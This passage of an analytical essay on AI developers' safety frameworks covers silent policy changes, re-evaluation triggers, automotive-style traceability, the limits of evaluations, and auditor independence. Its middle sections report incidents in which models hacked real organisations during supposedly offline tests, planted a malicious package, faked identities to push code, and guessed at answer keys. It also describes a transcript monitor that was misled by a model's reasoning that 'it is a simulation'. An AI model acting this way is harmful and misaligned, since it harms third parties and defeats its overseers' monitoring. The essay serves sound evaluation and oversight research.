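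If progress had reached 2.5 times its 2020–2024 pace under the old wording, Google could hardly have denied that this was substantial. With the new wording, it could compare the pace with that of a faster period or decide that 2.5 times isn't enough.

Zhu's rules ignore changes to examples that leave the rule itself intact, which could cover the change to "2x", but the dates were part of the rule. Google also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could accelerate research no longer meets the definition until somebody has used it that way.

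### How reliable the figures are

The biggest weakness of the study is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, settled the doubtful cases. The later checks all used Claude models too. Agreement between the models shows that the procedure is fairly repeatable, but they could all be misreading the rules in the same way. It would also have been better not to rely only on Anthropic's own models to check the coding of Anthropic's policy.

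The lenient rate is much less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because Zhu relabelled many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on the three labels was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

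Developers therefore seem to leave more than half of their material changes without a full announcement, but the share they don't mention at all is quite uncertain. Zhu has no figures for other industries, so we can't tell from this study whether AI developers are unusually bad at writing changelogs. The omissions don't prove that anyone meant to hide something, because someone who writes a changelog theme by theme can easily forget the individual commitments under each theme.

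### The duty to explain and the case for a full list

California and the EU already have rules about revisions. Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each framework update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The EU's AI Office gets unredacted access to the update within five business days of its approval. The public may see much less, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

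Zhu objects that a developer can meet either duty without identifying every changed commitment. For example, it could justify a change by writing that it had "revised the evaluation schedule to allow more thorough testing", without telling readers that the interval had doubled. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so this gap could spread.

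Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for one of Anthropic's changes might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | When to reassess a model comprehensively |
| Version 2.2 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements |
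| Version 3.0 | A risk report every three to six months |
| Direction | Mixed: reports may come sooner, but growth in compute no longer triggers one |
| Results to review | Every "no new assessment needed" decision based on the fourfold rule |

In its announcement, Anthropic gave the new schedule but didn't mention that it had removed the fourfold rule. The last row goes beyond Zhu's proposal and serves as an impact analysis, since it directs readers to the evidence that the change affects. At 20 minutes per entry, listing all 86 changes would take about 29 hours, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

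Zhu would also accept a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for several versions of its policy but not for 3.0, its largest rewrite. The redline for the next version, 3.1, marked all five material changes that Zhu found, but Anthropic fully announced only three of them in the changelog and version history.

A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line without showing which edits matter. Developers should publish both a redline and a list of changes. Readers could learn what changed from the list, then check the redline for anything the developer had left out or considered immaterial.

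Zhu's statistics give only weak support for this proposal. Developers that published more items in their changelogs tended to have lower strict rates, but there are only eight pairs. Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which published 6 items for 21 changes and had a rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which published 12 items for 42 changes and had a rate of 57%. Both published two items for every seven changes, so the number of items per change can't explain the difference. The better argument for the proposal is that a complete list identifies every change.

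The changelog entries in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) vary widely. The entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. The entry for 3.4 is far more useful because it explains that the threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, the threshold would not be met if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI and AI brought it back to normal.

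Readers also need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the entries. In early 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them. A trace record that cites "version 1.1" could refer to either text. A safer record would also include the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

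### What triggers a new evaluation

Frameworks and laws differ widely on how much a model can change before its developer has to look at it again:

| Source | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report | Risk report |
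| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Separate analysis of that model |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Transparency report |
| EU Code | Material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to | Full assessment and updated report |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, it grows ninefold a year. A fourfold increase then takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month rule in version 2.2 would have required an assessment first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold increase would take 3.8 months.

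The fourfold rule would therefore have mattered most if AI progress sped up, which Anthropic now says has happened. Its current policy still requires an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also requires one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. But both triggers depend on Anthropic's judgement, whereas anyone with the training records could have checked for a fourfold increase.

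In version 2.0 of its framework, from July 2026, Naver also dropped both its aim to evaluate its systems every quarter and its aim to do so sooner if performance rose sixfold.

SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer, which must describe in its framework how it decides. The transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, but the statute doesn't expressly require the developer to have run those assessments on the modified version.

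The EU Code is stricter about timing. Its examples of changes that can require an update include further training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

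"Material" still needs interpretation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which METR offers as an illustration, not a recommendation, has more concrete triggers for short evaluations. They include each doubling of effective compute, the end of each phase of post-training (the training that follows a model's large initial run), and the moment before the model gets new tools. An eightfold increase in effective compute would trigger three short evaluations, each of which could lead to a longer one. An auditor could look up most of the triggering events in the company's records.

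### Three changes to one model

The developer of M-7, the invented model from the sample trace record, has tested it in several ways. The developer now wants to train the model further on programming, give it a web browser, and loosen a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions but also too many harmless ones.

For each change, the developer has to decide which evidence it can reuse, which is suspect and which it must redo:

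| Evidence on M-7 | Further training | Web browser | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, no internet, filter off | Redo | Redo | Reuse |
| Biology questions, no internet, filter off | Suspect | Redo | Reuse |
| Attempts to get past the biology filter | Suspect | Redo | Redo |
| Unauthorised actions during programming tasks, filter on | Redo | Redo | Suspect |
| Scores of novices who worked without M-7 | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse |

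The novices' scores are the easiest to keep because M-7 played no part in producing them. They may still go out of date, for instance if the search engines the novices used improve.

The looser filter affects the least evidence. The research tasks and biology questions ran with the filter off, so changing it can't alter those results. The programming tasks ran with it on, so that result is suspect until someone reads the logs. If the old filter never intervened, and the new one blocks only part of what the old one blocked, the developer can keep the result. The developer has to repeat the attempts to get past the filter, because those tested the old one.

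Adding a browser to M-7 affects every test of the model, even though the weights stay the same. M-7 could look up a biology fact it doesn't know, or follow harmful instructions hidden in a web page. The old results remain valid for M-7 without a browser, so the developer should keep them if it still offers that version.

Further training on programming will probably affect the model's performance on the research tasks and its behaviour while it programs. The biology results are harder to judge, because the further training didn't cover biology but did change the weights that produced those answers. Even the test of the filter is suspect, because the retrained model might phrase dangerous information in ways the filter doesn't recognise.

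If the developer releases the three changes separately, it has to redo seven tests and clear three suspect results. If it releases them together, it can run just four tests on the final version, but if the model then takes more unauthorised actions, the developer won't know whether the training or the browser caused the increase.

The EU Code allows this kind of reuse, because developers needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It also exempts a model from some duties, such as independent external evaluation, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. For a model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on short benchmarks, both general and risk-specific, must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.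 The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

None of the three changes to M-7 would easily pass. The further training is meant to raise the model's scores, the browser gives it new ways to cause harm, and the looser filter is a weaker safeguard. The test suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model much better.

### Why small changes to a model have no clear boundary

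In the steering example, the team could keep some of its results because an engineer could name the parts that the new sensor did not affect and show that their versions had not changed.

Developers can't point to a set of weights in a language model that holds its knowledge of biology and nothing else. The model has billions of weights, and further training can adjust nearly all of them at once. Developers can compare the files before and after training, but because most of the weights will have changed slightly, they can learn almost nothing about which abilities have changed. Training only a small add-on doesn't solve the problem, since every answer may pass through the add-on.

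An impact analysis that starts from the weights will mark every result as suspect. This is correct, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to test first. The automotive method works better for the tools, filters and access rules around the model, because they are ordinary software with version numbers. The developer can still miss a dependency, though. For example, the EU Code mentions that a model's written reasoning could become harder for people to follow. A monitor that reads this reasoning could then become less effective even though nobody had changed the monitor.

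The same problem makes a footnote in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework look too broad. Under the footnote, models distilled, fine-tuned or quantised from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is reasonable for quantising, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and is unlikely to add a dangerous ability. It is often reasonable for distillation too, in which a new model learns from the old one's outputs. But fine-tuning can target the ability that a threshold describes. A model just below High in biology could cross the threshold after training on laboratory protocols, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI would treat this as an exception. According to Zhu, OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the footnote.

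### What regression tests can recover

In a regression test, the developer reruns an old test after a change to see whether the result has changed. This can replace some of the information that trace links provide in a car, because the developer can look for effects without knowing how they would arise. For M-7, the developer could ask the retrained model the same biology questions with the same settings. If the score hardly changed, that would be a good reason to clear the suspect result.

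Small changes are easy to miss, though. A score of 50% on a test with 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the developer would need roughly 1,600 questions for each version, or fewer if it compares both versions' answers to the same questions. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If M-7 takes no unauthorised action in 500 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (3 ÷ 500). At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be 600 unauthorised actions daily.

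A regression test also can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. The retrained M-7 might have become good at finding flaws in industrial control software, but repeating the biology questions would not show it. Developers can partly make up for this with open-ended testing, in which experts explore the model without a fixed list of questions. The EU Code requires such testing as part of a full assessment.

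Several small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises a risk score by less than five points compared with the previous version. Five updates of four points each would all pass, but would raise the score by 20 points in total. The developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully evaluated snapshot. The EU Code largely follows this approach. It requires the earlier model to have completed the full process, although models released before the Code's publication can also qualify.

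### When the threshold and the model change together

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In November, it declared that it had met the threshold. The two findings can't be compared directly because the threshold had changed by November, as well as the models becoming more capable. The February threshold concerned AI that could fully automate entry-level research work.

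Someone who saw only "not met" in February and "met" in November might attribute the whole difference to better models. They also couldn't find out when Anthropic's models became able to do entry-level research work, if they have, because the policy no longer contains that threshold and Anthropic doesn't have to mention it in later risk reports.

Developers could solve this with little extra work by judging the same evidence against both the old and new wording in the first report after they change a threshold. Anthropic would have needed to add only a paragraph or two to its next risk report, discussing whether its newest model could fully automate entry-level research work, and wouldn't have needed to run new tests for this.

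## Whether evaluation results can verify claims about a model

A test result may not support the conclusion a developer draws from it, even if the developer's commitments, versions and trace links are all in order. How strongly a result supports a claim depends heavily on whether the claim is that a model can do something or that it can't.

Suppose M-7, the invented model from the earlier examples, breaks into a practice server, and the testers have checked that nobody helped it. This shows that M-7 can break into that server, even if its first fifty attempts failed. But if all 51 attempts fail, M-7 may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, set too short a time limit or left out a tool it needed.

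Safety decisions often depend on the second kind of claim, because a developer that releases a model without extra safeguards has to believe the model is below the threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

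### Offline tests that reached the internet

Readers can't interpret an evaluation result without knowing what the testers actually tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises whose documented conditions were wrong. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. But unknown to either company, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

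Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have gone online. (That is the number of runs it searched, not the number in which a model reached the internet.) It found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems:

- Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took credentials and user data.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.
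- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online before they attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the Claude models didn't need such a flaw because the test environment already had internet access.

A trace record for these runs could have looked correct. The sample record for M-7 lists "no internet" among its settings, and anyone filling in a similar record from Anthropic's prompt would have written the same. The car equivalent is a test recorded as run at −20 °C in a chamber whose cooling had failed. Engineers can catch that by logging the temperature. AI testers could have the test machine try to reach an outside address before each run and save the result. Anthropic says that checking the internet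 paths beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have helped.

The wrong setting also changes what the results mean. A run meant to test whether Claude could break into a fictional company may have partly measured its behavior on the open internet. A car engineer would mark every result from the affected environments as suspect until someone had checked the network logs.

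Like a test for an ability, Anthropic's search for incidents could miss what it was looking for. In August, the company found transcripts that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it still depends on what the scan flagged and how Claude judged it.

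### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to bring out what a model can or will do. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise and ran it 150 times. In 82% of the runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a backdoored package. The earlier audits had not detected the tendency that this scenario brought out.

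An automated auditor adapted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the 82% rate is probably higher than a fixed test would give. The exercise is good evidence that someone can lead Mythos 5 into such actions, but 82% isn't an estimate of how often the model would take them in ordinary use.

A single good result can also mislead, because it shows that a model can behave well but not how often it does. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped its attack by itself after recognising that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

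### Leaked answers

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers, especially if they are available online. Suppose M-7 can solve half the questions on a 100-question benchmark without memorized answers, but 30 of the questions were in its training data with their answers. It gets those 30 right from memory and solves half of the other 70, so it scores 65 instead of 50.

When the test is for a dangerous ability, the leak makes M-7 look more capable than it is, so a score below the threshold is still reassuring, provided the testers tried hard enough. The leak is a bigger problem when a high score is meant to show safety. If M-7 has memorised the right responses to a set of harmful requests, for example, its refusals are weak evidence of how it would respond to new ones.

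A model can also aim for the expected answer without any leak. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Such arguments appeared in about 2% to 3% of training episodes. In 15.5% of those, the model was guessing at the answer key, so this happened in well under 1% of all training episodes. In one, it concluded that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably had 6. These were training tasks, not safety evaluations, but a grader that checks only final answers can't distinguish a guess at the key from a solution.

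Developers can keep some questions private and write new ones for each model. Readers also need to know what the developer did about leaks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the items that evaluation reports should cover.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer will overestimate its safety. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, recognising the test seemed to make Mythos 5 behave worse. In 76% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful, the model treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

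Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was fake. It was, so these models might not have taken the same actions on a real system.

A model's statement that it is "only in a test" is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. In the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, and it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged the environment. In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what the model believed, but it withdrew that conclusion in September. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

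In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Both explanations predict better scores on the same tests, so repeating those tests wouldn't settle the disagreement.

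### From the test to ordinary use

Even if a model never suspects a test, small differences in its instructions can change what it does. Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from key moments in its incident and altered what the model saw:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
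| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Many of these actions only involved reading pages or data. Even so, a tester who used only the last version would report that Opus 4.7 leaves other companies' systems alone, while one who used only the first would report that it usually doesn't. Both results would be accurate for the conditions tested. To apply either to ordinary use, the developer has to know which conditions users create, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often conditions such as an impossible task arise in practice.

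The released product may also have safeguards that the testers switched off. Anthropic's coding tool has an automatic mode that checks each proposed action. Anthropic estimates that this check would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Claims about a model and claims about a product therefore need separate evidence. The product can also be less safe than the model, since it may have tools that the model lacked during the test.

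### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose M-7 takes no unauthorised action in 300 independent tasks. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at a 2% failure rate it would be 0.2%. The developer can therefore have 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, as in earlier examples, gives nearly the same limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

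The trials have to be independent. If the developer ran 30 tasks ten times each, and M-7 nearly always does the same thing when a task is repeated, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 300, and the limit is about 10%.

The tasks also have to resemble the ones the developer applies the result to. Three hundred tasks on web shops without a failure don't show that the failure rate in industrial control systems is below 1%. Attackers are a further problem because they choose their inputs and can try again. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

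### Failure rates in hardware and software

ISO 26262 sets a target far stricter than 1%. For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which is 34,000 years for one car. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach that total in 300 days, but they would be on the road before the testing was complete.

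Engineers calculate the rate instead. Suppose one of the steering system's torque sensors fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and comparing it with the second sensor catches 99% of those failures. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁹ undetected dangerous failures per hour, which is half the limit for the whole system. The calculation works because parts wear out or break at random, and engineers have failure data on many similar parts.

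Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer enters the wrong time limit, every car has the same error, and it causes trouble whenever the conditions that expose it occur. ISO 26262 therefore sets no failure rate for software and relies on disciplined development, with written requirements, reviews and tests. The tests are only part of the evidence, because engineers can also read the code and find out why each part is there.

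Nobody writes a language model's weights line by line to meet a requirement, so AI developers have much less of this other evidence. They have to rely more on evaluations than carmakers do on software tests, even though a typical evaluation can't demonstrate failure rates nearly as low as those engineers calculate for hardware.

### Learned components in cars

The closest comparison is a learned component in a car, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. In the machine learning (ML) processes of Automotive SPICE, VDA QMC requires these links:

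| Item | Links to |
|---|---|
| ML requirements | Software requirements or software architecture |
| ML architecture | ML requirements |
| Training and validation data | Data requirements |
| Test approach | ML requirements |
| Test data | Data requirements |
| Test results | Test approach |

The trained weights aren't on the list, and VDA QMC notes that the description of a model may not need to go down to single neurons. An engineer can trace the requirement to detect pedestrians in the rain to the training images, the test images and the results, but not to the part of the network that detects pedestrians.

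Automotive SPICE partly makes up for this with strict rules for the tests. The team has to specify how often each scenario appears in the test data, the expected result for every image and the pass/fail criteria. It must not use the test data for training, which directly addresses leaked answers. It also has to test the network twice, first as trained and then in the version that will run in the car, because the two may differ. AI developers could adopt all these rules for evaluations that have right answers. The second test would be particularly useful when customers get a different configuration from the one in the system card.

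Engineers could link requirements to a network's weights, but the links would explain very little. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) notes that software can identify the training examples that most influenced a given weight, yet nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. It also argues that engineers use neural networks precisely for tasks they have failed to break into small written requirements.

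Aravantinos and Diehl propose two other kinds of link. The first goes through a "domain coverage model", which divides a broad requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban areas" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each training image links to one of these parts, so a part with no images shows a gap in the training data. The second records the engineers' decisions by linking each new version of the network to the previous one and to the score it had to beat. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a team could cheat by leaving out its intermediate versions.

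A conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer objected that links to training data give no confidence that the trained network meets its requirements. The objection seems right, because the links show what the network could have learned, and the team still needs tests to find out what it learned.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar from the requirements-software company Jama Software, explain that nobody may be able to compute the probability of an error because the possible inputs are so complex. They give the example of a network that must miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour. They replace this with two requirements:

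- The network makes no such double miss in what appears to be 10⁸ (100 million) hours of driving.
- The team demonstrates sufficient diversity, for instance with different types of pedestrians.

About three million clean hours would be enough to support the original rate, so the first requirement is much stricter than the statistics require. But a car could spend all those hours on empty motorways. The second requirement addresses this problem, although somebody still has to decide how much diversity is enough.

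Under ISO/PAS 8800, data set requirements must meet the criteria in Clause 6 of ISO 26262 Part 8, which also governs the steering requirements. The data set requirements must be traceable to the AI system's safety requirements, and the team must be able to update them when it discovers a new dangerous situation.

Such discoveries are central to ISO 21448, the standard for systems that are dangerous without being faulty. Engineers look for conditions that make the system unsafe, such as heavy fog, and for situations nobody designed or tested it for. A network that passes every test in clear weather could have a perfect set of trace links and still be unsafe in fog.

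### A defined operating environment

Car makers can make the claim easier to support by limiting the conditions in which a system operates, known as its operational design domain. A shuttle bus might drive itself only in one town, in daylight and below 50 km/h.

Suppose the designers of a pedestrian detector distinguish three kinds of weather (sun, rain and fog), three kinds of light (day, dusk and night) and two road surfaces, which gives 18 combinations. If the detector misses no pedestrians in 300 independent images for each combination, or 5,400 in total, they can put an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate in every combination. Excluding fog and night leaves eight combinations, which need 2,400 images.

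The limit works only if the vehicle detects when it has left the permitted conditions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that contain machine learning. One template adds a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the shuttle example, an environmental guard could stop the bus when fog came in, so the designers wouldn't have to show that the detector works in fog.

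General-purpose AI has no such limits almost by definition, since Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Users may ask M-7 for a poem, a tax return or a laboratory protocol, in many languages and with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Even a crude list of 20 subjects, 50 languages, 10 sets of tools and 10 styles of request would give 100,000 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 30 million trials, and the list would still be incomplete. Some users also search for a model's weaknesses, whereas fog occurs regardless of a car's weaknesses.

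A developer can define a narrower product, such as M-7 offered only to a company's customer service staff, without a browser and with a filter on biology questions. The developer could then test the kinds of request those staff make and block or log the rest. This would support a claim about that product but not about M-7 itself, and the claim would no longer hold if someone stole the weights or found a way around the filter.

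### Claims that evaluations support well

Despite all this, evaluations are good evidence for several useful claims:

| Claim | Support from an evaluation |
|---|---|
| M-7 can do this | Strong after one checked success |
| This safeguard can fail | Strong after one checked failure |
| M-7 does this less often than M-6 in this test | Strong if the difference is large and the conditions are the same |
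| M-7 fails in less than 1% of tasks like these | Strong after 300 independent clean trials |
| M-7 can't do this | Depends on how hard the testers tried |
| M-7 will behave the same way in ordinary use | Weak unless the test closely resembles that use |

In one example of a checked failure, Anthropic tested whether the monitor it uses to review transcripts would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. One incident can't show how often the monitor fails, but it does show that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor, which is a specific problem Anthropic can fix.

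In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance with 150 runs each, but the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily be chance. Anthropic is cautious about using the exercise to rank its models precisely, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works.

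Developers could account for these differences when they write commitments. A rule that requires safeguards as soon as a model succeeds once at a dangerous task depends on a claim that evaluations support well. By itself, though, the rule rewards a developer for testing less thoroughly. The commitment should therefore also set a minimum testing effort, such as two weeks of work by five experts with every tool the product will have. If the experts found nothing, readers would at least know how hard they had looked.

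## Who checks the links

Most readers can't check a developer's report that five experts spent two weeks trying to make a model do something dangerous. They have the same problem with trace links, and the person who records a link can make a mistake or rush. In car projects, someone other than the author checks the important safety work, and ISO 26262 specifies how independent that person must be.

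### Confirmation measures and levels of independence

Part 2 of ISO 26262 has three kinds of check, which it calls confirmation measures:

- In a confirmation review, someone judges whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, is sound and meets the standard.
- In a functional safety audit, someone checks whether the team followed the safety processes it had planned.
- In a functional safety assessment, someone judges whether the product has achieved functional safety and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

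In the steering example, an auditor could find that the team had replaced a sensor without an impact analysis. An assessor could refuse to recommend acceptance until software requirement SSR-2 had a linked test.

The standard has four levels of independence:

| Level | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, though the check is only recommended |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
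| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The audit, the assessment and the review of the safety case require I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every ASIL. This is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL. If a low ASIL allowed a less independent reviewer, a team that underrated a hazard would also weaken the check most likely to catch its mistake.

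A colleague from another department can meet I3, so a project doesn't have to hire an outside company. The colleague's manager and budget must be separate from the project's, and the colleague must not answer to whoever decides on the release. An outside firm can be less independent in practice than such a colleague if it needs the project manager's approval for its next contract.

### Automotive SPICE assessments and their sponsors

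Car makers often ask their suppliers for an Automotive SPICE assessment. VDA QMC's guidelines define the sponsor as the person or organisation, inside or outside the company being assessed, that requests and pays for the assessment. There must be at least two assessors, and the lead assessor must record how independent they are.

Several rules make the assessors' own work traceable. Assessors must link each rating to its evidence and justify any departure from the rating rules. Their report includes their licence numbers and expiry dates. They also sign a log of the assessment, which goes to the body that certifies assessors, so someone outside both companies knows the assessment took place.

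Automotive SPICE assessment results are confidential and belong to the sponsor by default. VDA QMC considers them reliable for about 12 months, and only for the assessed project. A supplier generally can't use a good result from one site as evidence about another.

A customer that sponsors and pays for an assessment of its supplier wants to hear about problems, because it will have to live with the supplier's mistakes. A supplier that sponsors its own assessment may also want an honest result, but it has more to gain from a flattering one.

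Neither ISO 26262 nor Automotive SPICE is a law, and VDA QMC's guidelines are explicitly a non-binding recommendation. A supplier usually has to follow the two standards because its contract requires it, and a court may treat ISO 26262 as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. By contrast, countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates can refuse to approve a car.

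### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report on a "highly capable" model has significant redactions. Exempting unredacted reports makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a report published in full. But readers still can't check it against Anthropic's internal records, which is much of an auditor's job. Anthropic also decides which models are "highly capable" and which redactions are significant.

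Under ISO 26262, the chief executive's approval of a risk report wouldn't count as an I3 check, because the same person has authority over releases. Anthropic could appoint an internal reviewer who reports to the board and has a separate budget. It could do this without revealing anything to competitors or waiting for a model to become highly capable.

METR's reviews of the February and August reports show that outsiders have had more access than the policy guarantees. But voluntary access can vary from one model to the next. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company.

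### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to develop strong internal controls. An independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on those controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

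The agreement has no legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the agreement for not defining who may conduct an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. For example, one could hire the firm that designed its safety controls and limit the audit to the controls that work best. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right. ISO 26262 defines I3 in a few lines, and the signatories could have adopted something similar.

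The purpose of the audits is also a problem for tracing, because an auditor could find that a model works as its designers intended without reading the company's safety framework. To check the links, the auditor would need the framework as the list of requirements and the records that connect it to the evaluations.

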